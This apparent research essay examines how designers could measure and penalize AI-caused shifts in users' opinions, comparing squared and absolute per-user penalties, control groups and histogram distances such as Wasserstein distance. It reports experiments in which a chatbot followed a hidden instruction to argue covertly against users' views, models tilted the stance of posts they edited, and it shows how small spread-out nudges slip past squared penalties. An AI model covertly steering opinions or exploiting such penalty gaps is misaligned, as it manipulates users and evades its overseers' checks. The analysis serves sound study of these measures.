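The last row is based on the average shift in one field experiment, measured in standard deviations, and on the assumption that the noise is about as large as the spread of opinion. Absolute values do slightly worse than squares, with a factor of about 9.1 instead of 8.

The fourth power also arises outside this example. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) study a test that rejects when a sum of squares is large. They show that, in a simple model with one noisy measurement per effect, the test becomes powerless if the total squared effect, in units of noise, grows more slowly than the square root of the number of measurements. When everyone gets the same nudge, the total squared effect is $n(e/s)^2$, which exceeds $\sqrt{n}$ only when $n > (s/e)^4$.

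They also show that if a statistician knows only that the total squared effect exceeds some amount, and nothing about the directions, no test has a better worst case than the sum of squares. Effects are hardest to detect when they are all about the same size. A squared penalty pushes an optimizer toward this case, because spreading a given total shift equally across people incurs the smallest penalty.

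Effects are much easier to detect when they are known to agree in direction. According to *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013), when effects are widespread and share a sign, several standard tests succeed once $\sqrt{n}$ times the average effect becomes large. The number of users needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the average effect, as it does for the signed average. Unaffected users lower that average. If the system nudges only a tenth of users by 1 point and the noise is 10 points, the average effect is a tenth of a point, and the designer needs 40,000 users instead of 400.

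Geneticists face a similar choice when they test whether rare variants in a gene are linked to a disease. In *RAREsim2*, Murphy, Barnard and colleagues (2026) simulated genetic data for 5,000 people with a disease and 5,000 without. They compared a "burden" test, which adds up variants as though their effects all pointed the same way, with a test called SKAT, which is based on squares. The burden test was more powerful when the effects pointed the same way and a fairly large share of the variants affected the disease. SKAT was much more powerful when the effects were mixed. A third test, combining the two, did well in both cases. Murphy and colleagues suggest that variants with no effect may reduce the burden test's power more than SKAT's.

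The signed average isn't always better than the sum of squares at detecting opinion change. With 1,000 users and noise of 10 points per user, pattern A, which shifts all 1,000, and pattern E, which shifts only 20, both put the signed sum 3.2 standard errors above zero. Pattern A raises the sum of squares by only 0.2 standard errors, while pattern E raises it by 11. The sum of squares is therefore the better detector of pattern E, though it is very poor at detecting pattern A.

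Sums of squares can still reveal a common nudge given enough data. *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2023) shows that sum-of-squares tests can detect a significant total effect made up of effects too small to detect one at a time. Repeated measurement helps by reducing the noise for each user. If four readings of each change cut the noise $s$ from 10 points to 5, the number of users needed to detect a 1-point nudge from squares falls from 80,000 to 5,000. This reduces only measurement error, because asking someone the same question four times doesn't remove a real change of mood that lasts all week.

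### Why the designer needs a control group

The figures above assume that $s$ is known, but with squares it must be known very precisely. An average square of 101 could come from noise of 10 points plus a 1-point nudge, or from noise of 10.05 points and no nudge. An error of half a percent in the assumed noise level is therefore enough to create or hide the whole effect, and for a nudge of $0.034s$ an error of about 0.06 percent is enough. Adding more users gives the designer a more precise estimate of $s^2 + e^2$, but no way to separate the two terms.

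In principle, the designer could separate them using the shape of the distribution of sizes. Tsagris and colleagues describe how to estimate the average and standard deviation of a normal variable from its absolute values. For a nudge of $0.1s$, however, the difference in shape is so slight that detecting it would take about 2.4 billion users, and even a small departure from normally distributed noise would ruin the estimate.

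If the designer has kept the signs of users' opinion changes, the noise level is easy to estimate from the variance of those changes. Subtracting this variance from the average squared change leaves the square of the average signed change. This correction therefore works by using the signs, which the penalty discards.

A control group of people without the system shows how large the noise is, which the sizes alone cannot, because the group's measured changes contain noise but no nudge. The designer compares the average square in the two groups. Chance now affects both averages, so the required numbers rise. Detecting a nudge of $0.1s$ takes about 160,000 people in each group using squares, and about 800 using the signed average. The signed average also benefits from a control group, because a news event that moves everybody would otherwise look like an effect of the system.

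Users have to be compared with people outside the system's influence. Comparing each user with the average of all users would require no control group, but it would miss a nudge common to all of them, because the average would move too. *Degrading the Grade* describes a mild version of this error. When one instructor in a department of three deviates, the department's average moves by a third as much, so a third of the deviation goes unpenalized. If all three deviate equally, the average moves by the full amount and no deviation from it remains.

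### The same discount over time

A designer also has to decide how often to compare users with the baseline. Suppose a system moves a user up 1 point a month for a year. If the designer squares each month's change and adds the results, the penalty for the year is 12. If the designer squares the total change at the end of the year, the penalty is 12² = 144. In general, when a total change of $S$ points happens in $T$ equal steps and the designer squares each step, the penalty is $S^2/T$. For the same 12 points in daily steps, it would be about 0.4. The same formula applies when a total change is spread equally across $T$ users instead of $T$ steps.

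An allowance that resets each month permits even more drift. With an allowance of 5 points a month, a system could move someone from 20 to 80 within a year without penalty. Using absolute values penalizes steady drift in full, since twelve 1-point steps in one direction give a penalty of 12 whether the designer adds up the monthly shifts or measures the change over the whole year. But adding up the monthly shifts also gives a penalty of 12 for a user who moves up a point one month and down a point the next, and ends the year where they began.

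Designers have good reasons to compare over short intervals. Krakovna and colleagues use a stepwise baseline, which compares each step with what would have happened if the system had done nothing at the previous step only. Each change is then penalized once, and the system has no incentive to undo its completed work later to reduce the penalty. For opinions, though, this baseline already includes all the earlier nudges. Lindner and colleagues point out that the comparison leaves out the effects of every action before the most recent one.

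Delayed effects are a further problem. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks some steps later. By then, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so a direct comparison shows no damage. An article that changes a reader's mind only after weeks of reflection would go uncounted in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues propose simulating the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, then comparing the two. For opinions, this requires a model that can predict how an article will affect a reader weeks later.

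The baselines that Carroll and colleagues use don't reset, so a lasting shift counts again at every step. With squared distances, a user whose opinion drifts by 1 point a month would add 1² + 2² + ... + 12² = 650 to the penalty over the year.

*Social Attention and the Provider's Dilemma* (2010) studies how people react to gradual change by modeling a provider that makes its service less convenient in steps. If users adapt completely after each step, their chance of staying depends only on the size of the latest step. But if even a small part of the inconvenience lasts, it accumulates, and the provider loses many more users through many small steps than through a few large ones. A penalty that resets each month is therefore suitable only if last month's nudge no longer matters, which isn't the case when a change of opinion lasts.

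The interval over which changes are measured also affects detection. Suppose opinions wander at random by about 5 points a month and these movements persist. Detecting a nudge of 1 point a month by squaring each monthly change would require following about 420 users for a year. Squaring each user's total change over the year would require only about 35 users. Signed changes would require about 8 users at either interval, because the twelve monthly changes add up to the change over the year. All three figures assume that the designer knows how much opinions wander without the system. Measuring that over a full year requires keeping a control group off the system all year.

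## How large AI-caused opinion shifts are and which way they point

The examples so far have used a hypothetical shift of 1 point. In a field experiment that ended in autumn 2026, a chatbot quietly argued with its users for eight weeks and shifted their opinions by about that much on average. Other experiments report movements of around 10 points per person, but those figures count movement in either direction and include ordinary wavering that would have happened without AI.

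### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In one group of 1,422, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue briefly against the user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instruction, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a survey chatbot that openly argued against their view.

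The covert arguments moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the chatbot took (95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069), and the open conversation moved it 0.36. On the survey's five-point scale, these shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points, or about 1 and 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a vote. The covert arguments swung the vote about 1 percentage point toward the side argued, though this estimate is very uncertain (interval from −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation swung it 21 points.

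The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had encountered the subject.

The average therefore includes many people whom the chatbot never tried to persuade. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received at least one argument for the assigned side moved 0.068 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Length may explain some of the remaining difference, since the sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

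Because a squared per-user penalty discounts small changes, it would penalize covert nudges much less than open conversations per unit of opinion change. If everyone moved by the average shift for their group, a system could covertly nudge about a hundred users for the same penalty as one open conversation, and produce ten times the total shift.

People surely didn't all move by the average amount, but a randomized trial compares only group averages, so it cannot show how individual changes varied.

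Even the average shift was hard to detect. With 2,566 people answering the final survey, it was only 1.9 standard errors above zero. The researchers reached that precision by asking the same people about basic income several times before the experiment and adjusting for their answers. Without the adjustment, the standard error would have been close to 0.04 instead of 0.018, and the shift would have been indistinguishable from noise. Matching the precision without those earlier answers would have required four or five times as many participants. A designer who had only two histograms from samples of this size, with no link between a person's earlier and later answers, would have missed the effect.

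### An experiment that pushed both ways

The figure of 0.034 measures movement toward the side the chatbot argued, whichever side that was. The chatbot argued against each user's existing view, so it pushed opponents of basic income toward it and supporters away from it. The population's average opinion moved less because these shifts partly cancel out. In the table, positive numbers show movement toward basic income and negative numbers show movement away from it.

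| Method | Opponents | Supporters | Average shift if the camps are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert argument, eight weeks | +0.057 | −0.022 | +0.018 |
| One open conversation | +0.22 | −0.42 | −0.10 |

The covert group had 855 supporters and 468 opponents, and weighting the shifts by these numbers would reduce the net covert shift further, to about +0.006 standard deviations. A population penalty based on average opinion would be almost zero. But the gap between the camps narrowed by 0.057 + 0.022 = 0.079 standard deviations as each moved toward the other.

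The two methods shifted the average in opposite directions. Velez and colleagues note that arguments for basic income were easier to slip into a conversation than arguments against it. The subject came up in an average of 3.0 conversations with people the chatbot was steering toward the policy and 1.8 with people it was steering away. When everyone received a full conversation, the supporters moved further. A designer therefore can't infer which way a population will shift from the fact that a system argues equally hard on both sides. The covert figures deserve some caution because the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data, and by a rough calculation the gap between 0.057 and 0.022 is no bigger than its standard error.

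An earlier test on the same platform came closer to nudging everyone in the same direction. Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with one of two versions of the chatbot, assigned at random. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, whatever the user believed, and the other gave a balanced account. During the test, opinion was 0.17 standard deviations more favorable in the first group than in the second. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and over the following five weeks it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08. After about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

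If a population's opinion scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations is about 3.5 points. This is considerably larger than the covert effect, probably because the researchers made sure people talked about the subject. So a chatbot can move a whole group in one direction, but most of this shift had faded within two months.

### Tilted posts and simulated opinions

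A language model can also shift the stance of what people write without being told to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tested nine models from five families on 13 contested topics. The researchers told the models to turn people's arguments into social media posts, or to improve posts people had already written, and to keep the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the text before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

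The models changed the scores systematically. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved existing posts, it moved them toward "in favor" on feminism, abortion, climate change, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and toward "against" on atheism. Models from the other families mostly leaned the same way. The tilt correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. For example, the models spoke favorably of atheism when asked but made people's posts about it less favorable. A designer who audits a model by asking for its opinions could therefore miss which way its edits shift posts.

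The main analysis leaves out edited posts that took the opposite side from the original, because few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view. These reversals are still evidence about which way the shifts point, and the table shows how often they happened with Gemma and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favor | Gemma: in favor to against | Luna: against to in favor | Luna: in favor to against |
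|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Luna reversed fewer posts than Gemma, but on four of these five topics its reversals went mostly in the same direction. In one case, another model took a sarcastic post about cracking ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and rewrote it as a sincere warning with a hashtag for climate action.

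Some of the apparent reversals may be classification errors. The classifiers correctly identified the stance of only about 82 percent of the original posts on feminism, and they might misclassify a post when a model replaces its hostile language with cheerful language. The researchers reduced this problem by using only original posts that the classifiers had labeled correctly, and they suggest using human judges in future. But ordinary error would not easily explain why reversals on feminism were so much more common in one direction than the other.

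All of these results come from measuring texts. To estimate the effect on opinions, the researchers used a mathematical model of a social network. At each step, a person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions their contacts appear to hold. The AI edits each person's posts, so contacts see a slanted version of that person's opinion.

The simplest case shows how a small tilt can grow. Suppose everyone puts weight $k$ on their original opinion, everyone's total influence on others is the same, and the AI pulls every post a fraction $p$ of the way toward some point $\nu$. If the average original opinion is $a$, the long-run average $A$ must satisfy

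$$A = k\,a + (1-k)\big[A + p(\nu - A)\big]$$

and solving for the shift gives

$$A - a = \frac{1-k}{k + (1-k)p}\; p(\nu - a)$$

The last factor, $p(\nu - a)$, is the one-off bias, the average change the AI would make by editing everyone's original opinion once. The fraction in front of it is the amplification. If the average original opinion is 50 and the AI moves posts 5 percent of the way toward 80, the one-off bias is 1.5 points. When people give their original opinion a weight of 0.5, the long-run shift is 1.4 points, slightly less than the bias. The shift rises to 3.1 points with a weight of 0.3 and to 9.3 points with a weight of 0.1.

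The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the edits Gemma had actually made. When 60 percent of users adopted the AI, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the simple formula above, amplification this large requires people to give their original views at most about a tenth of the weight. The simulations also assume that adopters accept every edit and that readers respond to the edited posts as they would to sincere ones.

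Real people might reject the edits, or notice that a post doesn't sound like its author. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* does, though, cite experiments in which an opinionated writing assistant changed the opinions people expressed, without their noticing. It didn't test whether reading the tilted posts changed anyone's mind, and it calls for a large study on a real platform to find out.

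If the network effect is real, a good control group is harder to find, because people who don't use the AI would still read posts from people who do, and their opinions would shift too. Comparing users with non-users on the same network would then underestimate the AI's influence, perhaps badly. Randomizing whole communities that have little contact with each other would reduce this problem.

The direction of a tilt can also depend on a single design choice. The same researchers replicated a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, and tested it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. Grok's explanations backed the post's stance more often when the post opposed abortion, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers traced this to one line of the published instructions, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives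 if necessary". Without that line, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that such tilting is legal in the European Union and that neither its AI Act nor its Digital Services Act is likely to prevent it.

### Movement that would have happened anyway

Experiments that measure how far each person moved find much larger shifts. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading language models. Three quarters of them discussed a policy area, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who discussed policy moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. On a 0-to-100 scale, that is about 9 and 13 points.

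These averages ignore direction and use the person's first answer as the baseline, so they count every hesitation and careless click as change. According to the noise formula from the previous section, random variation in people's answers with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between the two surveys would produce an average movement of about 0.94 points without any influence.

But some of the movement had a direction. Hewitt and colleagues plotted the net change on each of the 65 policy questions against the change in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens discuss policies with one another and question experts. The two were positively associated for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). Random wavering wouldn't produce this association, and the researchers found no evidence of the association among people who had talked about travel. The six models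 also had similar effects. Their effects appeared to differ on one of the 12 topics, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The conversations did not significantly change the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which grew by 0.03 points (p = 0.71). In the deliberative polls, the gap shrank by 0.31 points. The standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1, but the rise was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' sycophancy might explain why the conversations didn't reduce polarization, but they didn't test this.

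A control group shows more directly how little we can learn from gross change. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 people who discussed a policy in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to examine their own reasoning, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. The study recorded everyone's opinion on a seven-point scale at the start, just before the discussion and at the end.

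| Preparation | Average movement before the discussion | People who changed their answer before the discussion | Average movement from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 30.1% | 0.73 |
| Written questions | 0.30 | 23.0% | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 17.4% | 0.79 |

Over the whole experiment, people who had no contact with the chatbot changed their opinions as much as people who did. A per-user penalty that used the starting opinion as its baseline would count 0.73 points per person against the chatbot, or about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Using the video group as the baseline would reduce the penalty to zero. Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. That inference also depends on their separate finding that the direction of change was similar in all three groups, because the groups could have moved equally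 far in different directions.

The answer also depends on when the designer measures. Just before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot had moved 0.18 points further than people who had watched the video. During the discussion, the video group moved more and caught up. The chatbot seems to have brought forward some opinion changes that talking to other people would have caused anyway.

Across all three groups, the net shift in average opinion was 0.34 points against police use of live facial recognition and 0.33 points against work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. On ending federal funding for public broadcasting, the net shift was 0.05 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The gross total of about three quarters of a point per person doesn't show that two of these policies lost support and the third didn't.

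### Whether small shared shifts matter

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion by chatbots is less of a risk than many people fear. They argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, which users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

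The effect also did not clearly build up over time. Weekly surveys detected no shift in any of the seven weeks they covered, and no upward trend. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the subject received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but the covert instruction did not shift their opinions any more.

But Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. If a system moved everyone in the previous section's bell-curve population 0.034 standard deviations toward support, support would rise from 50 to 51.4 percent. The field experiment did not try to move everyone in the same direction.

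Much of the disagreement depends on whether shifts share a direction. Suppose six equally popular assistants each move their users by 1 point. If each assistant's direction is random, the national average typically moves by about 0.4 points. If they all push the same way, it moves by the full point. The similar tilts across model families, and the similar effects of the six models in *DeliberationBench*, suggest that people can't count on the effects of competing products to cancel out. A shared direction isn't necessarily harmful, since the models might be passing on the same accurate information.

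In the social media test, about 58 percent of the shift remained after three weeks, equivalent to keeping about 84 percent each week. If the system caused a new shift every week and each one faded at that rate, the total would level off at about six times the weekly shift. A weekly shift of 0.2 points would then hold opinion about 1.2 points above its baseline for as long as the new shifts continued. This calculation is rough because the measured shift didn't fade at a constant rate, but it shows that influence that fades can still have a lasting effect if the system keeps renewing it.

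The field experiment was also unlikely to detect amplification through social networks, because its few thousand participants were spread across three states and had little opportunity to influence one another. A tilt that reached most people in a community might have a larger effect, but the evidence for that comes from simulation, and the field experiment is much stronger evidence about what happens to real people. It gives good reason to doubt that one company could quietly change many minds on one issue in eight weeks, but it is less reassuring about an unintended tilt that several popular products share for years.

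*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It calls for restraint partly because Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so nudging them toward its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. It also warns against a "homogenization of views". Claude may still share its views and call some claims false, but by default it should generally avoid volunteering political opinions, and it should favor ways of talking that help people reason for themselves.

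This guidance describes how Claude should behave in a conversation and doesn't measure how far its users' opinions have moved. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not always follow it. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the two models on Velez and colleagues' platform. In simulated conversations with an opening for basic income, it followed the hidden instruction and argued its assigned side 53 times out of 60.

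## Penalties on the distribution of opinion and what they register

The chatbot that argued covertly about basic income barely moved its users' average opinion, but it brought supporters and opponents slightly closer together. A penalty on the average would not have registered that change, though a penalty on the spread of opinion might have. Both are population penalties, because a designer can compute either from two histograms. Each misses different kinds of change, as do the other common ways of comparing two histograms.

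### The average and the majority line

A designer can penalize the size of the gap between the average score with the system and without it. This gap, which is net change divided by the number of users, is 1 for the common nudge (pattern A) and the concentrated push (E), and 0 for exchange (B), mean-preserving polarization (C) and offsetting (D).

A penalty on the average can also remove the advantage of a large audience, which per-user penalties leave in place. Suppose the system gains $g$ for each point it moves a user upward, and the designer penalizes the square of net change with weight $W$. If the system nudges $N$ users by $c$ points each, its payoff is

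$$gNc - W(Nc)^2$$

which is largest when $Nc = g/(2W)$. The best total shift is therefore the same for any number of users. With $g = 0.02$ and $W = 0.00001$ it is 1,000 points, which is a full point each for 1,000 users but only a thousandth of a point each for a million.

In a vote, what matters is the share of people above some line. With the line at 50, that share starts at 50 percent in the invented population and changes only in pattern E, where it rises to 52 percent. (In D, 50 users end at exactly 50, so the share would be 55 percent if the designer counted them as supporters.)

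The other patterns don't change the share because nobody starts near the line, but real populations usually have people there. If opinion scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, moving everyone up 1 point raises the share above 50 from 50 to 54 percent. The rise is roughly the size of the nudge times the height of the curve at the line, which is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. In the earlier example the standard deviation was 20, so the same nudge raised the share by only 2 percentage points.

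The share of users above a threshold makes a poor penalty by itself. If the threshold is 50, moving a user from 49 to 51 counts as much as moving one from 0 to 100, and moving a user from 51 to 100 doesn't count at all.

### Spread

Mean-preserving polarization by definition leaves the average opinion unchanged, so a penalty on the average does not register it. It does change the histogram, which a designer can measure and penalize in other ways. For example, the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the average) is 10 at the baseline and 11 in pattern C.

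Hewitt and colleagues found that this measure rose by about 0.1 points after conversations with language models. It had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls.

The standard deviation does not detect the common nudge, since moving everyone together leaves it at 10. It also responds strongly to a few people far from the average. Pattern E raises it to 11.36, more than the polarization of the whole population does in C. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) offers a measure closer to what people usually mean by polarization. It compares a population with the most polarized version of that population, in which everyone below a chosen cutoff sits at the bottom of the scale and everyone above it sits at the top. A shorter distance to that extreme means more polarization. With a cutoff of 50, the average distance is 40 points at the baseline, 39 in C and 39.4 in E, so C ranks as more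 polarized than E.

A designer must also decide whether to penalize narrowing. Pattern D lowers the standard deviation from 10 to 9.25. If the penalty covers only increases, the system can make everyone's views more alike without penalty. If it covers any change, a conversation that helps two camps find common ground is penalized as much as one that drives them apart.

A large change in the distribution can leave both the average and the standard deviation the same. Suppose the system leaves 200 users at 30 and 800 users at 55. The average is still 50 and the standard deviation is still 10, but the share of users above 50 has risen from 50 to 80 percent.

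### Comparing the histograms bin by bin

To catch changes like that one, the designer can compare whole histograms. One way is to add up the differences between the bins and halve the total, which gives the total variation distance:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of people in bin $k$ without and with the system. It ranges from 0 to 100 percent and is the smallest share of the population that would have to change bins to turn one histogram into the other.

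The answer depends on how wide the bins are and where their edges fall. With ten-point bins (40 to 49, 50 to 59 and so on), pattern A registers nothing, because 40 and 41 are in the same bin, as are 60 and 61. With one-point bins, A registers 100 percent, the maximum, because every user changes bins. Pattern C registers 50 percent with ten-point bins that start at 40, because the users who go from 40 to 39 cross an edge. If the bins run from 35 to 44, 45 to 54 and 55 to 64, C registers nothing.

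Part of the problem is that the penalty ignores the distance between bins. A user who moves 1 point across an edge counts as much as a user who moves 50 points. In pattern E, the system turns 20 mild opponents into strong supporters, but the measured change is only 2 percent with either bin width.

The invented population exaggerates the problem because everyone starts at one of two scores. In a smooth bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, a 1-point nudge registers as a change of about 2 percent with either one-point or ten-point bins. Because of sampling noise, though, two surveys of 1,000 people each would differ by about 17 percent with one-point bins and about 5 percent with ten-point bins, even if no opinions had changed. Wider bins reduce this noise but can hide movement within a bin.

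### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far opinions would have to move. Political scientists often call it the earth mover's distance: one histogram is a pile of earth, the other is a set of holes, and the distance is the least work that fills the holes. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, defines it through a plan $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the share of the population that the plan carries from score $i$ to score $j$:

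$$W_1 = \min_T \sum_i \sum_j T_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

The plan must turn the baseline histogram into the actual one. The result is in points of opinion per person. The subscript 1 means that each move counts by its plain distance; other versions use the square of the distance or another power. *Multi-population opinion dynamics model* (2023) argues for using this measure on opinions partly because it is a true distance, which equals zero for identical distributions.

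On a single scale, nobody has to search through plans. The formula reduces to

$$W_1 = \int_0^{100} |F(x) - G(x)|\,dx$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of people at or below score $x$ without the system and $G(x)$ is the share with it. *Evaluating Policy Effects through Opinion Dynamics and Network Sampling* (2025) uses this simplification to compare a sampled distribution of opinion with the true one. In pattern A, the two curves differ by 0.5 between 40 and 41 and again between 60 and 61, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In E, they differ by 0.02 all the way from 40 to 90, which also gives 0.02 × 50 = 1.

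| Pattern | Shift in average | Share above 50 | Standard deviation | Ten-point bins | One-point bins | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 50% | 10 | – | – | – |
| A. Common nudge | 1 | 50% | 10 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| B. Exchange | 0 | 50% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| C. Mean-preserving polarization | 0 | 50% | 11 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| D. Offsetting | 0 | 50% | 9.25 | 55% | 55% | 1 |
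| E. Concentrated push | 1 | 52% | 11.36 | 2% | 2% | 1 |

No measure in the table detects exchange, because exchange leaves the histogram unchanged. The Wasserstein distance detects the other four patterns but has the same value for all of them, so the designer also needs the shift in the average to tell a common nudge from polarization.

### Why the distance never exceeds individual change

The Wasserstein distance can't be larger than the average absolute individual change, because the definition used in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) takes a minimum over all possible transport plans.

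Suppose each of $N$ users makes up a share $1/N$ of the population. The users' actual changes of opinion are one possible plan, since moving a share $1/N$ from $b_i$ to $x_i$ for every user $i$ turns the baseline histogram into the actual one. The average distance moved under this plan is the average of $|x_i - b_i|$, which is the average absolute change. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance over all plans, so it is at most the average absolute change.

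There is a lower limit too. Every plan that turns the first histogram into the second has the same average signed movement, namely the difference between the two averages. The average distance moved can't be smaller than the size of the average signed movement. Putting the two limits together,

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i\right| \;\le\; W_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |c_i|$$

The Wasserstein distance therefore lies between net and gross change per user. In patterns A and E, all three quantities are 1. In C and D, net change is 0 and the other two are 1. In B, only gross change is 1.

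Where the distance falls within these limits depends on which scores users cross and in which direction. At any score $x$, the difference between $F$ and $G$ is the net share of users who crossed $x$, while gross change counts everyone who crossed it in either direction. The two are equal unless some users move up through a part of the scale that others move down through.

A designer with no linked record can thus establish a minimum for average individual change. If the true distance between the histograms is 3 points, users moved at least 3 points on average, but a distance of zero doesn't show that nobody moved.

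With exact measurements, penalizing the Wasserstein distance does no more to prevent a common nudge than penalizing the sum of absolute changes, since both penalties equal 1 point per user in pattern A. They differ when the readings are noisy. With noise of 10 points per user, a 1-point nudge raised the average absolute change by only 0.04 points. If that noise has the same distribution with and without the system, the Wasserstein distance is still exactly 1, because the noise blurs both histograms equally and the nudge moves the whole blurred histogram up 1 point. The same noise does weaken the penalty on polarization. In pattern C, it makes the two groups overlap and, if it follows a bell curve, reduces the distance from 1 to about 0.71.

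### Two samples of strangers

The two histograms can come from separate random samples, even of different sizes. Hung's example compares 500 citizens with 50 elected representatives on a left-right scale.

But sampling introduces an error that never averages out. Two samples from the same population almost never match exactly, and because a distance can't be negative, every mismatch produces a positive distance. If opinion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points and hasn't changed, the expected Wasserstein distance between two samples of 1,000 people is about 1.1 points, as large as the true distance in pattern A. With 100,000 people in each sample, it falls to about 0.1 points.

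Hung warns against a common remedy, the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data to see how much the result varies. The existing samples already differ by chance, so the new ones reproduce the inflated distance. Hung recommends a permutation method, which estimates how large the distance would be if the groups did not differ. The researcher pools the two samples, reassigns people to groups at random many times and measures the distance each time. The observed distance counts as evidence of change only if it is unusually large compared with these distances.

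Sampling error also weakens the penalty's effect on very small nudges. As a nudge grows from zero, the expected distance barely rises at first, just as the average absolute change did, so a nudge smaller than the sampling error adds little to the system's penalty. The designer can shrink this flat region by surveying more people. Adding users doesn't help with the per-user version, because the error there is in the measurement of each person's opinion.

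A designer who wants to protect opinions on several questions at once, including how they combine, needs far more data than for a single question. According to Hung, the error on one question shrinks with the square root of the sample size $n$, so halving it takes four times as many people. With $D > 2$ questions, the error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/D}$, so halving it for seven questions could take $2^7 = 128$ times as many people. Hung suggests that the resulting bias may have inflated an earlier finding about economic development and political representation, which appeared when researchers combined seven issues but not when they used a single one.

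### Low impact as an earlier population penalty

Earlier work on very powerful AI systems also proposed penalizing a difference between distributions. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) wanted a penalty that would keep such a system from transforming the world while it made paperclips or filtered spam. Their baseline is the world in which the system never turned on. To make that world possible, they send the "on" signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

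They describe the world with millions or billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that a system could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. If $V$ is a full set of values for these features, $X$ means that the system is on and $\neg X$ that it is off, one of their penalties is

$$R = \max_V \big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|$$

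These are probabilities of different futures, but the same calculation can be applied to an opinion histogram, which contains shares of people. The penalty would then be the largest change in any one bin. With one-point bins, it is 50 percentage points for A, C and D and 2 for E. Once the system has changed one bin by some amount, it can change the others by up to that amount without adding to the penalty. The choice of bins matters here too, and Armstrong and Levinstein note only that continuous variables need "a sensible binning".

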